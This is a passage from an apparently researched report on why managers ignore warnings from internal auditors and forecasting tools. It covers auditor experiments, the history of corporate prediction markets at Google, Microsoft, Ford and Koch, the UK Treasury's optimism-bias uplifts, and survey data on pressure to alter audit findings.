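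Cuellar's later dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, defined the deaf effect broadly to include a manager not hearing bad news, ignoring it or overruling it. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) used this definition to sort 11 cases that senior internal auditors in the Netherlands had described to the researchers. Nine of the cases were in financial services and two in public transport.

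Some managers did not hear the warning because they gave the auditor no chance to deliver it. One stopped answering an auditor's calls but picked up within two seconds when a colleague rang. Others listened to the warning but ignored it, and one told the head of audit that auditors lacked the knowledge to judge such a complicated project. Overruling a warning took more effort. In one company, an auditor had to update a note with major concerns before it could go to the project's steering committee, and by then it had lost its effect. Another auditor had cordial meetings with a risk director who praised the work, and only slowly realized that the meetings were a way of keeping the warning from affecting the project.

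These examples show why a manager's friendly reception is poor evidence of support. They also bear out part of the theory, because in two of the cases the project manager's incentives depended on delivering on time.

Feeling in control may have a similar effect. Sarens and Nuijten report that Cuellar, drawing on case studies, suggested that executives who are confident in their own skill and their control over a project will see bad news as less relevant. Such executives would be deaf to warnings without intending to hide a failure, much like those in sincere denial in Bénabou's model. A successful record could therefore make a project owner harder to warn, and several managers in the Dutch cases had impressive records.

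All 11 auditors eventually went over the manager's head. The companies halted three of the projects and redirected or restructured five others. But the auditors chose which cases to describe, and none involved a badly informed auditor or a project that succeeded despite the warning. Some warnings are false alarms, and these interviews don't show how often a manager was right not to listen.

### Partner or opponent

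Auditors often see themselves as helping managers, while the managers see them as police. Sarens and Nuijten found that either role could work if both sides agreed on it. One auditor was happy to be a policeman because people at that company lost their jobs if they disregarded an audit. In another case, a small group of directors met privately with the auditor, stopped arguing over who had caused the trouble, and changed the project's direction without anyone losing face.

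The relationship between auditors and managers broke down when the two sides misread each other. Some auditors kept offering more evidence to managers who already saw them as enemies. Others had joined a project to help improve its security or controls, and later had to report that it could not continue as planned. Their managers felt betrayed, and one threatened to ruin the auditor's career. An auditor who helps a project day to day may be welcome while advising on how to finish it, but that help may do nothing to prepare the manager for advice to stop.

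An experiment in *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* directly tested the partner and opponent roles. The participants were 93 postgraduate accounting students in Belgium, 78 of whom gave usable answers. Each played a senior manager at an insurance company who had inherited a prestigious pensions project. An internal auditor, Mr Johnson, warned that the project should not continue as planned. Half the students read that he had a long history of helping project teams, while the rest read that he liked to expose failings and embarrass project owners. The scenario also gave him either strong or weak support from the executive board.

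Students who saw the auditor as a partner were much less likely to continue. The coefficient was −0.41, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between the groups, and the relationship explained a further 16% of the variation in their decisions. Board support had almost no effect on average (−0.003). It helped when the auditor was an opponent and seemed to do slight harm when he was a partner. With about 20 students in each group, that last result could easily disappear in a larger sample.

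The partner effect is large partly because the descriptions were so blunt. Students in one group read that managers treated Mr Johnson as "an OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED", so it is unsurprising that they trusted him less than the other students did. The experiment shows that a distrusted auditor has trouble getting people to listen. It does not show whether an honest but unpopular auditor has the same trouble, though unpopularity is the more common problem for someone whose job is to find fault.

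Auditors can also change how they phrase a warning. *Can nudging with descriptive norms help internal auditors stop runaway information systems* (Nuijten, Verbraak-Kolevska and Keil) tested adding a descriptive norm, a statement of what people in the same position usually do. For instance, an auditor might mention that most managers who receive such a warning change the project. In two experiments, both this nudge and a better relationship with the auditor reduced the deaf effect indirectly, by changing what participants saw as the social norm.

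This fits Hanson's argument that a manager finds it harder to refuse a tool once most firms use it. But an indirect effect is weaker evidence than a plain difference in decisions, because it depends on participants' reports of what they thought the norm was. The nudge also has to be true, so an auditor can't cite such a norm at a company where managers routinely ignore warnings.

### Does reporting to the board make auditors franker?

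Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested the IIA's preference for board control with 172 experienced internal auditors in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*. They compared auditors who reported to management with those who reported to the audit committee, the directors who oversee audit.

The auditors who reported to the committee rated fraud risk lower than those who reported to management. They saw more personal danger in taking a high rating to the committee than to management, so they lowered it. A report to the committee can embarrass managers in front of the directors, and the auditor has to keep working with those managers. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee can itself threaten auditors' independence.

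*An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) found mixed effects of whom internal auditors report to. The experiment gave 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. Some read that their company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. In that group, auditors who reported to senior management rated the risks closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the audit committee. Where audit was not a training ground, the reporting line made no significant difference to the risk ratings. However, auditors gave the investment a more favourable recommendation when they reported to the committee, which Hoos and colleagues had not expected.

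In an earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman, auditors who expected to move into management were reportedly less objective, and giving the audit committee more power over their promotion made them even less objective. Auditors may lose objectivity when someone else controls their career, whether that person is an executive or a director.

*The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) found that internal auditors in the United States and India who were on their way to management judged risks much as career auditors did. The combination of auditor type and reporting line had no significant effect. In another experiment, practising internal auditors rated control risks higher when their chief reported mainly to the head of the audit committee. They also rated fraud risk higher, but that difference was only marginally significant.

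Together, these experiments do not support a confident claim that moving auditors under the board will make their reports franker. The results conflict, and those from Norman and colleagues' large sample of experienced auditors suggest the opposite. But the experiments measure how an auditor rates a risk on one occasion, and none tested whether board control protects the audit budget or the head of audit's job.

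How serious auditors judge a problem to be may depend as much on the type of problem as on who reads the report. In Gramling and Schneider's *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to call a weakness serious if it concerned the "tone at the top", meaning the example that leaders set, than if it concerned a specific process. Auditors may therefore play down the problems that most implicate senior executives.

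### Imagined jobs and real ones

In Park, Im and Keil's experiment, participants rated their willingness to report the defects immediately at an average of 5.3 out of 7, even though the scenario warned them that they could lose their job if the project ran late and they were found responsible. The auditor with a house and a family actually faced a comparable threat and kept quiet. Role-plays probably overstate how often people speak up, because participants answer anonymously, know what an honest person is supposed to do, and don't risk their own jobs.

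The experiments probably also overstate how readily managers listen. A student who plays a project owner for 20 minutes has not spent three years defending the project or promised it to the board. The Belgian students also had little work experience, about three months on average. According to the same chapter, Nuijten and colleagues had earlier found similar results with students and practitioners, which makes inexperience less of a worry. The low stakes remain a problem, because practitioners in a role-play have no more to lose than students do.

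Differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the average ratings because anonymity affects every group. But a scenario can make one factor unnaturally prominent, sometimes by putting it in capital letters. A real employee learns how a manager takes bad news over months, from small reactions that may contradict each other. Any punishment may come a year later, as a missed promotion.

These experiments also provide little evidence about which roles back a tool, because researchers usually gave every participant the same job and varied the circumstances. They did not give the same warning to a project owner, a finance chief and a company lawyer and compare the responses. Participants playing the project owner also could not cut Mr Johnson's budget or abolish the audit department.

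## Company forecasting markets: who started them and who ended them

Managers at some companies have shut down prediction markets. The table covers seven markets at six companies. It draws on *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of Google, Ford and Koch Industries, and *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007), slides by a member of Microsoft's prediction markets team. Samotsvety describe the two oldest markets, and Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, describes what happened to Google's.

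| Market | Who started it | Who traded | Who used the prices | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, by 1998 | A researcher, Gerhard Ortner | A few dozen people | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hewlett-Packard, by 2002 | Researchers, with the university Caltech | A few dozen people | No known lasting user | Apparently when the Caltech collaboration ended |
| Microsoft, from 2003 | Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research | Staff in product and finance groups | Groups tried them out | Still running in 2007, but early users had not adopted it |
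| Google, from 2005 | Five employees, as a side project | Any employee; about 1,460 did | Executives saw them, and at least once changed a plan | Wound down after its founders left |
| Google, from 2020 | An employee, Dan Schwarz | More than 10,000 employees | Mostly individual employees | Still running in 2026 |
| Ford, 2010 | Unknown | 902 staff with relevant expertise | Planners choosing features for future cars | Discontinued |
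| Koch, from 2008 | A senior manager in strategic planning | 57 invited employees | The planning team | Discontinued |

The evidence for the last two endings is a single blog comment by Robin Hanson. He was replying to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), which reported the published version of the study. Hanson wrote that whether the markets had worked depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued them. Another blog, Information Transfer Economics (2015), repeats his remark and points out that an older draft of the study names Koch, a conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. The published paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls the company "Firm X".

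As far as these records show, nobody who started a market was running a project it covered. The founders were researchers, engineers and a planner, who had little to lose from a bad price. Some project owners elsewhere may have started markets. *Inkling*, an account by the head of the firm that supplied Ford's and Koch's software, describes an IT manager who wanted vice-presidents to know that a project was in trouble. The manager's options were to do nothing, write to them anonymously, or hide the problem by asking for money for consultants. A project owner in that position might welcome a tool that revealed the problem for them.

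### What the founders wanted

Researchers ran the two oldest markets to test whether the idea worked. At Siemens, traders were sure that a software project would miss its deadline, although the company's planning tools suggested that it could still finish on time. At Hewlett-Packard, traders' forecasts of printer sales beat the official forecasts in six of eight cases. Both markets used real money, and the companies subsidized the trading. Researchers can move on once they publish their results, so a market needs someone inside the company who still wants its forecasts the following year.

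Microsoft's market began in its research arm. In 2006 a new system under the corporate strategy group replaced the first, and by November 2007 the new system belonged to the advertising and commerce group. Berg lists seven product groups and two finance groups that had tried the markets. Twelve of the questions were about when a product would be ready, and others covered bug counts, hiring, sales and profit margins.

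Google's first market was a "20% time" project, which employees chose themselves and worked on for part of the week. In *Putting crowd wisdom to work*, Cowgill (2005) names four fellow founders and says Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, gave some help. Staff bet artificial currency for raffle prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. The market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives, such as launching a product on time, and Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website.

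The bets were anonymous, and Cowgill told IT Business (*Google searches for way to improve business decisions*) that "nobody has any incentive to kiss up". Prendergast's model describes that incentive. But *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that only 1,463 of the 6,425 account holders ever traded. The traders were more likely than other employees to be programmers, to work at headquarters or in New York, and to belong to email lists about investing or poker.

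Ford ran markets on weekly sales of six models and on whether proposed features would interest a focus group. It said in 2011 that it had dropped ideas for a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of the trading. This is the clearest case of a company using market prices to stop something, though such ideas have fewer defenders than a project with a budget and staff.

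The founder of Koch's market was the most senior known sponsor, and wanted to train colleagues as well as get forecasts. "They fail to think probabilistically, or confront their mistakes when they happen," the founder said. The market had the best participation, with 57 of the 58 people invited taking part and averaging 220 trades each. But all the serious questions were about outside events, such as commodity prices, unemployment and elections, so the market could hardly reveal managers' own failing projects.

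### Better than the experts, but too hopeful about deadlines

Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared market prices with experts' forecasts. Cowgill was not a neutral judge, because he had helped found Google's market and later received money and data from the company for research, but the tests are straightforward. They use mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses, so missing by 200 cars counts four times as much as missing by 100.

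Ford's official forecaster predicted each model's weekly sales 11 days before the week began. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared those predictions with the market's forecasts from immediately beforehand, for six models over 13 weeks. The market's mean squared error was about 25% lower, which means that its typical miss was about 14% smaller. This result is only suggestive on its own, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two methods were equally accurate (p = 0.104). Cowgill and Zitzewitz also calculated which mixture of the two forecasts best matched actual sales. The market got a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so the expert still knew something that the traders didn't.

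Google had no formal forecasts to compare with its market prices. But when the organizers set up a market on, for example, the number of Gmail users, they asked the Gmail product manager to divide the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely. Those ranges amount to a forecast by someone close to being the project owner. First-day market prices had a mean squared error 27% lower than such forecasts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In similar comparisons at Koch, the improvement was 8% to 9%. The Google and Koch experts may have put less effort into setting ranges than Ford's forecaster put into a forecast that the factories relied on.

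None of these comparisons was about deadlines, which matter most for revealing a failing project. In slides, Berg described Microsoft's schedule markets as "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so", but acknowledged that there was too little data to score them properly. Google's markets did worst on deadlines. In its two-outcome markets, which included questions about deadlines, the outcome better for Google traded at an average price of 46%. It happened only about 20% of the time, judging by the returns that Cowgill and colleagues report.

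A biased price can still be a useful warning. Google advised its teams to set objectives that they would meet 65% of the time. A price of 46% was far too optimistic, but a manager could have seen from it that a typical target was in trouble.

Ford's staff were too optimistic about new features. Features that divided employees never reached the required level of interest in a focus group. Betting on a good outcome in Ford's markets always meant buying, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't separate optimism from a preference for buying. Their 2013 draft reports an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the abstract of the 2015 paper mentions it only at Google.

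Project insiders explain part of the bias at Google. Cowgill and Zitzewitz defined insiders as members of a project's team and anyone they named as a friend, or who named them as one, in a staff survey. Insiders made 10% of the trades and tended to be optimistic, perhaps because they wanted to impress management or believed in their own work. Newly hired employees were also too optimistic. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the price of good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Inexperience and mood seem more likely than strategy to explain these last two findings.

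Longer-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but mostly had no stake in the project, were less optimistic and made more money. The optimistic bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. This correction depended on letting knowledgeable people from other teams trade. A company that restricts a market to the project team, perhaps for secrecy, would exclude the people who bet against the optimistic insiders.

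### What executives did with a bad price

Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive to lead an important new area, and traders in its forecasting market expected it to fail again. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive brought up the market price and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" among the staff. The executive then explained that management had looked into the problem, adjusted its plans for the new team and made hard decisions about whom to look for. Google filled the post that quarter.

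This is a counterexample to the view that leaders always resist such tools, and to Hanson's account of managers who want to keep their excuses. But it was an easy case, because everyone already knew about the six missed quarters, the executives could fix the problem themselves, and nobody had to cancel anything. It also doesn't prove that the market price caused the change. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test this by randomly choosing which objectives had a market, but calculated that Google had too few objectives for the test to detect any plausible effect.

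The episode also shows that traders can lose a bet because their warning worked, as happened to anyone who bet that Google would keep failing. A commenter in the online discussion *The death and life of prediction markets at Google* argued that traders would learn from this to avoid questions that executives can influence, which would make those markets less accurate.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz, however, know of four companies where senior management had a market closed or limited after the market forecast problems with a project. One of these, a project they could not name, became a "high-profile debacle". Berg reports that some of Microsoft's schedule markets undermined management, and that one was stopped early. Microsoft may already be among the four companies. No one has counted the companies where management saw a bad forecast and left the market alone.

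Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest several motives for the closures. Executives who expect their performance to disappoint may prefer a vaguer measure of it. They may also already know about a project's problems, in which case the market's main effect is to reveal them to staff and dampen useful optimism. A forecast that a major project will fail could also be inside information, which would require the company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early.

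Google had a real legal concern about its markets. In an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Varian said that the questions managers most wanted answered were so sensitive that anyone who saw the price might become an insider under securities law. Google ran no markets on the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. This concern gives a company that is honest with investors a reason to limit who can see a market, but the same legal advice would have helped a company like SCANA conceal the truth while it was telling analysts that its reactors were on schedule.

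Lower down, managers had other objections. Berg's list includes these:

- "Markets are anti-management."
- Needing a market is a sign of a dysfunctional organization.
- Betting on failure leads to failure.
- The company already has adequate forecasts.
- Gambling is bad, and games don't belong at work.
- Somebody has to pay for it.

Berg adds that good project managers were reluctant to accept that a schedule might be outside their control. Everyone could see the prices, sometimes before management had a plan for dealing with them. The slides advise finding a patron high enough in the organization to see a market through, because it may have to run "despite resistance from middle management". Hanson also had the impression that middle managers resisted markets. Berg and Hanson were both promoting markets, but Berg had watched managers use them.

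A vendor's story shows how one person can block the adoption of a forecasting market. *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (Taylor, 2010) reports that the start-up Crowdcast ran a trial for a maker of household lubricant, and the market beat the company's official forecast on every measure. The head of sales, who had been there for 20 years, ignored the evidence, and Crowdcast did not win the contract. At a video game company, Crowdcast found that more senior staff made worse forecasts of review scores, and senior staff are unlikely to pay for a tool that regularly shows this.

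### Why the markets stopped

Responding to Berg's talk, Hanson found it puzzling that few people were interested in the schedule markets even though they were a big success. In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (Hanson, 2007), he listed eight theories of why and proposed choosing between them by working out where their predictions differ and checking those predictions against coded cases. There are too few documented cases for a proper test, but the table compares each theory with the evidence.

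| Hanson's theory | Evidence from the documented markets |
|---|---|
| The added accuracy isn't worth the time | Microsoft groups that already had forecasts often saw no need for better ones |
| People avoid new methods unless they pride themselves on novelty | Microsoft's finance staff worried about disrupting established routines; Google, a young company, ran a large market |
| Using a market admits that a team is doing badly | Microsoft managers raised this objection |
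| Markets threaten existing forecasters | The lubricant company's head of sales ignored a better forecast, but Ford ran a market alongside its own expert |
| Companies fear breaking insider trading laws | Varian gave this as the main problem at Google |
| Companies fear leaks to outsiders | Microsoft worried about bad publicity from markets on outside events |
| Managers want room to shade forecasts for their superiors | Microsoft's middle managers resisted, and project managers disliked schedules they didn't control |
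| Managers want the same room with staff and outsiders | Microsoft's managers disliked prices that everyone could see before they had a plan |

Each theory has some support, but if self-protection were the main cause, the finance groups at Microsoft should have been keener on the markets than the product groups, and they weren't. Berg reports that finance staff saw no need to improve on their existing methods, and that their traders often knew little beyond the official forecast. Sales groups also showed little demand. The finance groups' lack of interest counts against the prediction that finance staff will back such tools because they gain from warnings, though these markets forecast sales and margins, not which projects to cancel.

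The self-protection explanation fits product groups better. Their schedules were usually wrong, staff were enthusiastic, and the markets were accurate, so the tool should have been most useful to them, but managers still objected. Berg also gives a practical reason for their lack of interest: nobody cares about the forecast when a project is on time, and nobody has time for it when the project is late.

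Some markets seem to have ended because they caused trouble and managers stopped them, and others because they bored people. Berg warns that a controversial market might not be repeated but an uncontroversial one "may fizzle". Organizers have to find a question that people care about and that no powerful manager would rather leave unanswered.

Some markets ended when their founders left, but the departures explain the timing better than the cause. Google's first market wound down because its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. If executives had relied on its prices, somebody would have found it a new owner, since companies replace people whose work they need. The ending is therefore also evidence of weak demand.

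Running a market also takes more work than it seems to. Samotsvety estimate, very roughly, that Google's employees spent $1.5 million worth of working time on the first market, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. Google's second market lets any employee propose a question, but a team of moderators has to rewrite the badly worded ones. Samotsvety also point out that a company might not notice if its decisions became 20% better, and so might abandon a tool that was helping.

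The choice of questions may have done more damage than their wording. Schwarz, who created the second market, wrote in an essay quoted in the online discussion that it included a question on whether Google would put language models into Gmail by spring 2023. Executives could find that out by asking the Gmail team, and would rather have known whether Microsoft would put them into Outlook. Schwarz concluded that forecasting a company's own progress means dealing with the "moral mazes" its managers face, while forecasting competitors avoids nearly all of that. A market limited to competitors is easier to keep, but it can't reveal the company's own failing projects.

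Markets may also be no more accurate than other methods. The dissertation *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did no better on long-term questions than the Delphi method, where experts give anonymous estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. In a laboratory task, markets did about as well as Delphi and ordinary meetings. Participants found markets harder to use and discounted their results more often. A manager who prefers a meeting to a market may be choosing an equally good method that people trust more.

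Low demand probably ended more of these markets than fear of bad news did. Hewlett-Packard's markets, Google's first and most of Microsoft's lapsed without any known fight. Self-protection better explains the sudden closures. It may also have made people afraid to propose markets on sensitive projects, which would leave no record. Companies also have good reason to keep an embarrassing closure quiet, so the known cases are probably an undercount. Samotsvety are much surer that companies fail to adopt markets than they are of any explanation.

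### Accurate forecasts that nobody asked for

Public markets can help show whether company markets closed because of low demand or office politics, since no project owner can close a public market. Schwarz examined the two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk (2026). Together they handle billions of dollars in bets a month, mostly on sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections. Schwarz picked out 6,797 markets that might be useful and looked for signs that anyone besides the gamblers was using them.

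He found clear demand for forecasts of risks such as wars, where journalists quote the prices and energy traders and shipping companies can act on them, but little demand for forecasts on most other subjects. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, but no hospital system or government body seems to have adopted them. Metaculus, a forecasting website where Schwarz used to work, has produced well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact".

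If institutions ignore accurate forecasts that embarrass nobody, self-protection can't be the whole reason that companies ignore their own. But the comparison is limited, because a hospital has other sources on next month's Covid cases, while a chief executive may have no other honest source on whether a product will ship. Public markets also seldom cover the specific questions that an organization needs answered to make decisions. In *Behind the scenes*, Collier's interview with Schwarz, Schwarz calls writing good questions one of the major bottlenecks. He expects chatbots to meet much of the demand for forecasts instead, though he has a commercial interest in that view because he now runs a company that sells AI forecasting.

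### A forecast that a finance ministry imposed

In Britain, a body that pays for projects made the people who run them use a forecasting tool. In the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its guidance on judging public spending proposals, the Treasury (the finance ministry) told departments to add an explicit allowance for optimism bias to their cost and time estimates. The consultancy Mott MacDonald had reviewed large public projects for the Treasury and found that early estimates tended to be too low. In 2004 the Department for Transport issued more detailed guidance by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI.

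The transport guidance used reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from the results of similar projects rather than the details of its plan. The method builds on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people planning a task focus on its details and neglect how similar cases turned out. The forecaster collects a group of similar past projects, works out how far each exceeded its budget, and decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable.

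Suppose that ten earlier rail projects exceeded their budgets by 0, 0, 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 100%. Five of the ten overran by 20% or less, so a new project estimated at £100 million needs an extra £20 million, called the uplift, to have an even chance of staying within budget. Eight of the ten overran by 40% or less, so an 80% chance requires an uplift of £40 million.

The Treasury supports uplifts because it has to find the money when a project overruns, and its officials don't build railways or depend on any one of them for their careers. Departments and local promoters have an incentive to underestimate costs, because a low estimate makes a project more likely to win approval. The Treasury also controls the money, so it can demand an uplift from a department that would never have volunteered one. None of the corporate markets in the table had a sponsor with that kind of power over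 the projects being forecast.

The tool is also less insulting than a market. An uplift applies to every project of its type, so nobody has to suggest that a particular manager is dishonest or incompetent. In that respect it resembles cost accounting in Hanson's example. It needs no traders or prizes, and it helps officials decide how much money to set aside, which they must do anyway. It therefore avoids several of the problems that weakened the corporate markets.

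Another early user of the new uplifts was also outside the project. In 2004 the consultancy Arup, working for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, reviewed the business case for a proposed Edinburgh tram line and used the uplifts to check the promoter's figures. Arup thought the promoter might have allowed too little for optimism.

Reference class forecasting reveals less than a market can. It shows that rail projects usually overrun, but not that a particular project has a faulty design its engineers already know about. A generous budget may also encourage a project team to spend it. Departments can't abolish the uplift, but they can argue about its size. The Treasury's guidance allows a smaller uplift if a project team shows that its risks are under control, and the team supplies much of that evidence.

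## Audits and risk officers: who asks for them and who leans on them

In an external audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's financial statements. Like an internal audit, it can expose a failing project, though that is seldom its main task. Lenders and shareholders, like the British Treasury, pay for work that other people manage, but the law has not always required companies to give them an external audit. Researchers have studied which companies chose to have one when the law did not require it.

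### Companies that chose an audit

*The Demand for External Auditing* (Chow, 1982) studied American companies in 1926, before federal law required listed companies to have audits. Once a company has borrowed money, its shareholders can gain at the lenders' expense, for instance by paying themselves large dividends or taking gambles whose losses would fall mostly on the lenders. Lenders expect this, so they charge more interest or write limits into the loan contract. Those limits do little to protect lenders unless someone trustworthy checks the accounts.

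Shareholders can therefore gain by paying for an audit themselves. As a hypothetical example, if an audit lowers the interest rate on a company's 10 million loan from 8% to 7%, it saves 100,000 a year in interest. Chow found that companies with more debt, and with more loan terms tied to accounting figures, were more likely to hire an auditor. Managers who own more of the company have interests closer to those of other shareholders, so the theory also predicts less demand for audits in such companies, but Chow did not test this prediction.

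Family businesses are a useful comparison because the owners often run the company and have less need of an auditor to watch managers for them. Carey, Simnett and Tanewski (2000), in *Voluntary demand for internal and external auditing by family businesses*, surveyed 186 of them. Internal audit was more common than external audit, and many businesses paid an outside firm to do it. Conflicts of interest among owners, managers and lenders helped explain which businesses had external audits, but the evidence that they explained internal audit was weaker. Businesses with one kind of audit also tended to have the other.

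In a later study of private family firms, Corten, Steijvers and Lybaert separated owners' demand for audits from lenders'. Their results suggest that when owners worry about managers, checks on the accounts that are cheaper than a full audit are enough, but that conflicts between owners and lenders increase demand for audits.

The evidence on boards comes mainly from Australia, where in 2000 no rule required listed companies to have internal audit. In *The use of internal audit by Australian companies*, Goodwin-Stewart and Kent (2006) combined survey answers from 450 listed companies with their annual reports. Only 34% used internal audit. Among those with their own audit team, almost 60% employed just one or two auditors.

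Company size had the largest effect on the use of internal audit. Goodwin-Stewart and Kent estimated that a company with ten times the assets of another had about three times the odds of using it. A separate risk management committee doubled the odds, enough to raise a one-in-three chance to one in two, and an independent board chair nearly doubled them. More than 90% of the risk committees included some directors, so the committee and chair results both suggest that demand came partly from the board. But the proportion of non-executive directors made no clear difference, and neither did the audit committee's independence or how often it met.

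Debt had no clear effect in Australia either. If anything, companies with more debt tended to have smaller audit teams. This is probably because lenders see the external auditor's opinion but rarely an internal audit report, so they have little reason to press for one.

Senior managers may want internal audit too. Goodwin-Stewart and Kent argue that the managers of a large company can't watch everything themselves, so they use auditors to keep control of the people below them. That would fit the prediction that chief executives back tools aimed at other people's projects. But companies with more lines of business were no more likely to have internal audit, and those with their own audit team had fewer auditors, though the argument implies they should use it more. Larger companies may be more likely to have internal audit simply because small ones can't justify the cost.

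All these results are associations between a company's characteristics and its audits. None of the researchers observed who proposed an audit or who objected. The same cautious director might have set up both the risk committee and the audit team, in which case neither led to the other. A company may also have an audit that the law doesn't require and its managers don't want, for example because a bank made it a condition of a loan.

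*Voluntary Auditing*, a review of this research, reports that studies of voluntary demand for audits suggest regulators may not always need to require them. This conclusion applies less well to unsafe projects. A lender can refuse to lend and a shareholder can sell, but a stranger whom a product might injure usually has no contract with the company and can't bargain for an audit.

### How often managers tell auditors to change a finding

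Companies that have auditors don't always let them report freely. Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor of accounting, and Patricia Miller, then a partner at Deloitte, studied this for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). They surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), they found that:

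- nearly 55% had at least once received an instruction to omit or modify an important finding;
- 49% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area;
- nearly 32% had received an instruction to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

The 32% figure shows that executives sometimes ask for an audit because it will hurt a rival. Byrne's support for a review of SCANA's contractor was a milder example. Counting the audits that executives request would therefore overstate their interest in hearing bad news about their own work.

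Miller's slides on the project define political pressure as leaders manipulating internal audit for personal benefit or "to protect an organization". That covers both an executive hiding theft and a manager who sincerely thinks a finding is wrong and would do needless damage. The Journal of Accountancy's *Internal pressures challenge internal auditors' objectivity* (2015) reports that some of the disputes ended once the auditor and the executive had talked the finding over. Richard Chambers, then president of the IIA, told the magazine he would not call the pressure commonplace, but said it was "not that uncommon, either".

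A much larger survey in early 2015, reported in Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure*, asked internal auditors of all ranks around the world a similar question. It asked whether anyone had ever directed them, at any time in their careers, to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding or report. Of about 10,000 who responded, 23% said yes, 65% said no and 11% preferred not to answer. Among heads of internal audit, 29% said yes.

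The 29% is only about half the 55% in the earlier study, though Rittenberg treats it as corroboration. Geography doesn't seem to explain the gap, since 25% of North American auditors of all ranks said yes, close to the worldwide figure. The wording may explain some of it, because an auditor told to "modify" a finding could truthfully report that in the first survey and still answer no in the second, which asked only about significant changes to valid findings. Auditors who had been pressured may also have been more likely to answer a short survey about politics than a long one about their profession.

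Rittenberg also combines the auditors who preferred not to answer with those who reported pressure, which gives 34% of all auditors. This is better treated as an upper limit, because some people decline such questions out of caution or loyalty. But the refusals matter in some places, such as China (including Taiwan and Hong Kong), where 9% reported pressure and 26% would not say. The 9% is therefore poor evidence that auditors there work free of pressure.

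Both surveys asked about whole careers, so a single incident in 20 years counts as much as constant interference. The answers also depend on auditors' own judgement that their findings were sound, and the IIA, which represents internal auditors, has an interest in showing that they need protection. Even if the true share among heads of audit is nearer 29% than 55%, being told to change a finding at some point is still a common experience in the job.

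### Who applies the pressure

The table shows where the pressure came from, according to the 2,564 auditors in the larger survey who had experienced it. They could name more than one source, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Source of the pressure | Heads of internal audit | Audit directors and managers | Audit staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| Operations managers | 25% | 26% | 21% |
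| Finance chief | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Legal counsel | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Chief compliance officer | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Chief risk officer | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| The internal audit department | 9% | 34% | 44% |

The table suggests which executives an audit head should expect interference from, but it doesn't measure how likely each kind of executive is to interfere. Every company has a chief executive, but many have no chief risk officer, and the head of audit deals with some executives far more than others.

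Operations managers are the closest group here to project owners, and theory predicts that they will resist. The reasons for the pressure on auditors also fit this prediction. Rittenberg reports answers from 278 auditors who had been pressured. In both small and large audit departments, at least 70% of them said that an operational audit would have reflected badly on important managers. Far fewer mentioned executives misusing company money.

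The finance chief's place in the table is more surprising, because finance staff should gain from learning about waste. But finance chiefs are responsible for the accounts and for many of the controls that auditors examine, so audit findings often embarrass them. The audit head may also report to the finance chief day to day. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), based on a survey of 373 audit heads, found that this was usual in listed and privately held companies outside financial services. Most audit heads also reported separately to the board or its audit committee.

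Directors also applied pressure. The combined figures for the board and the audit committee suggest that directors had pressured up to 18% of the audit heads who had been under pressure. This makes the experimental finding that auditors were wary of the audit committee more credible.

Few auditors named lawyers, but a lawyer's influence can be indirect. In one of Miller's examples, a chief executive followed legal counsel's advice and refused to meet the head of audit, to avoid having direct knowledge of a problem. An auditor might reasonably blame the chief executive for that rather than the lawyer. Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that company lawyers had sometimes confronted auditors to protect an executive, and that auditors felt pressure not to tell certain people about a finding so that those people could later deny knowing about it. These cases suggest that one reason lawyers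 might resist a tool is that its written warnings can be used in court as evidence of what an executive knew.

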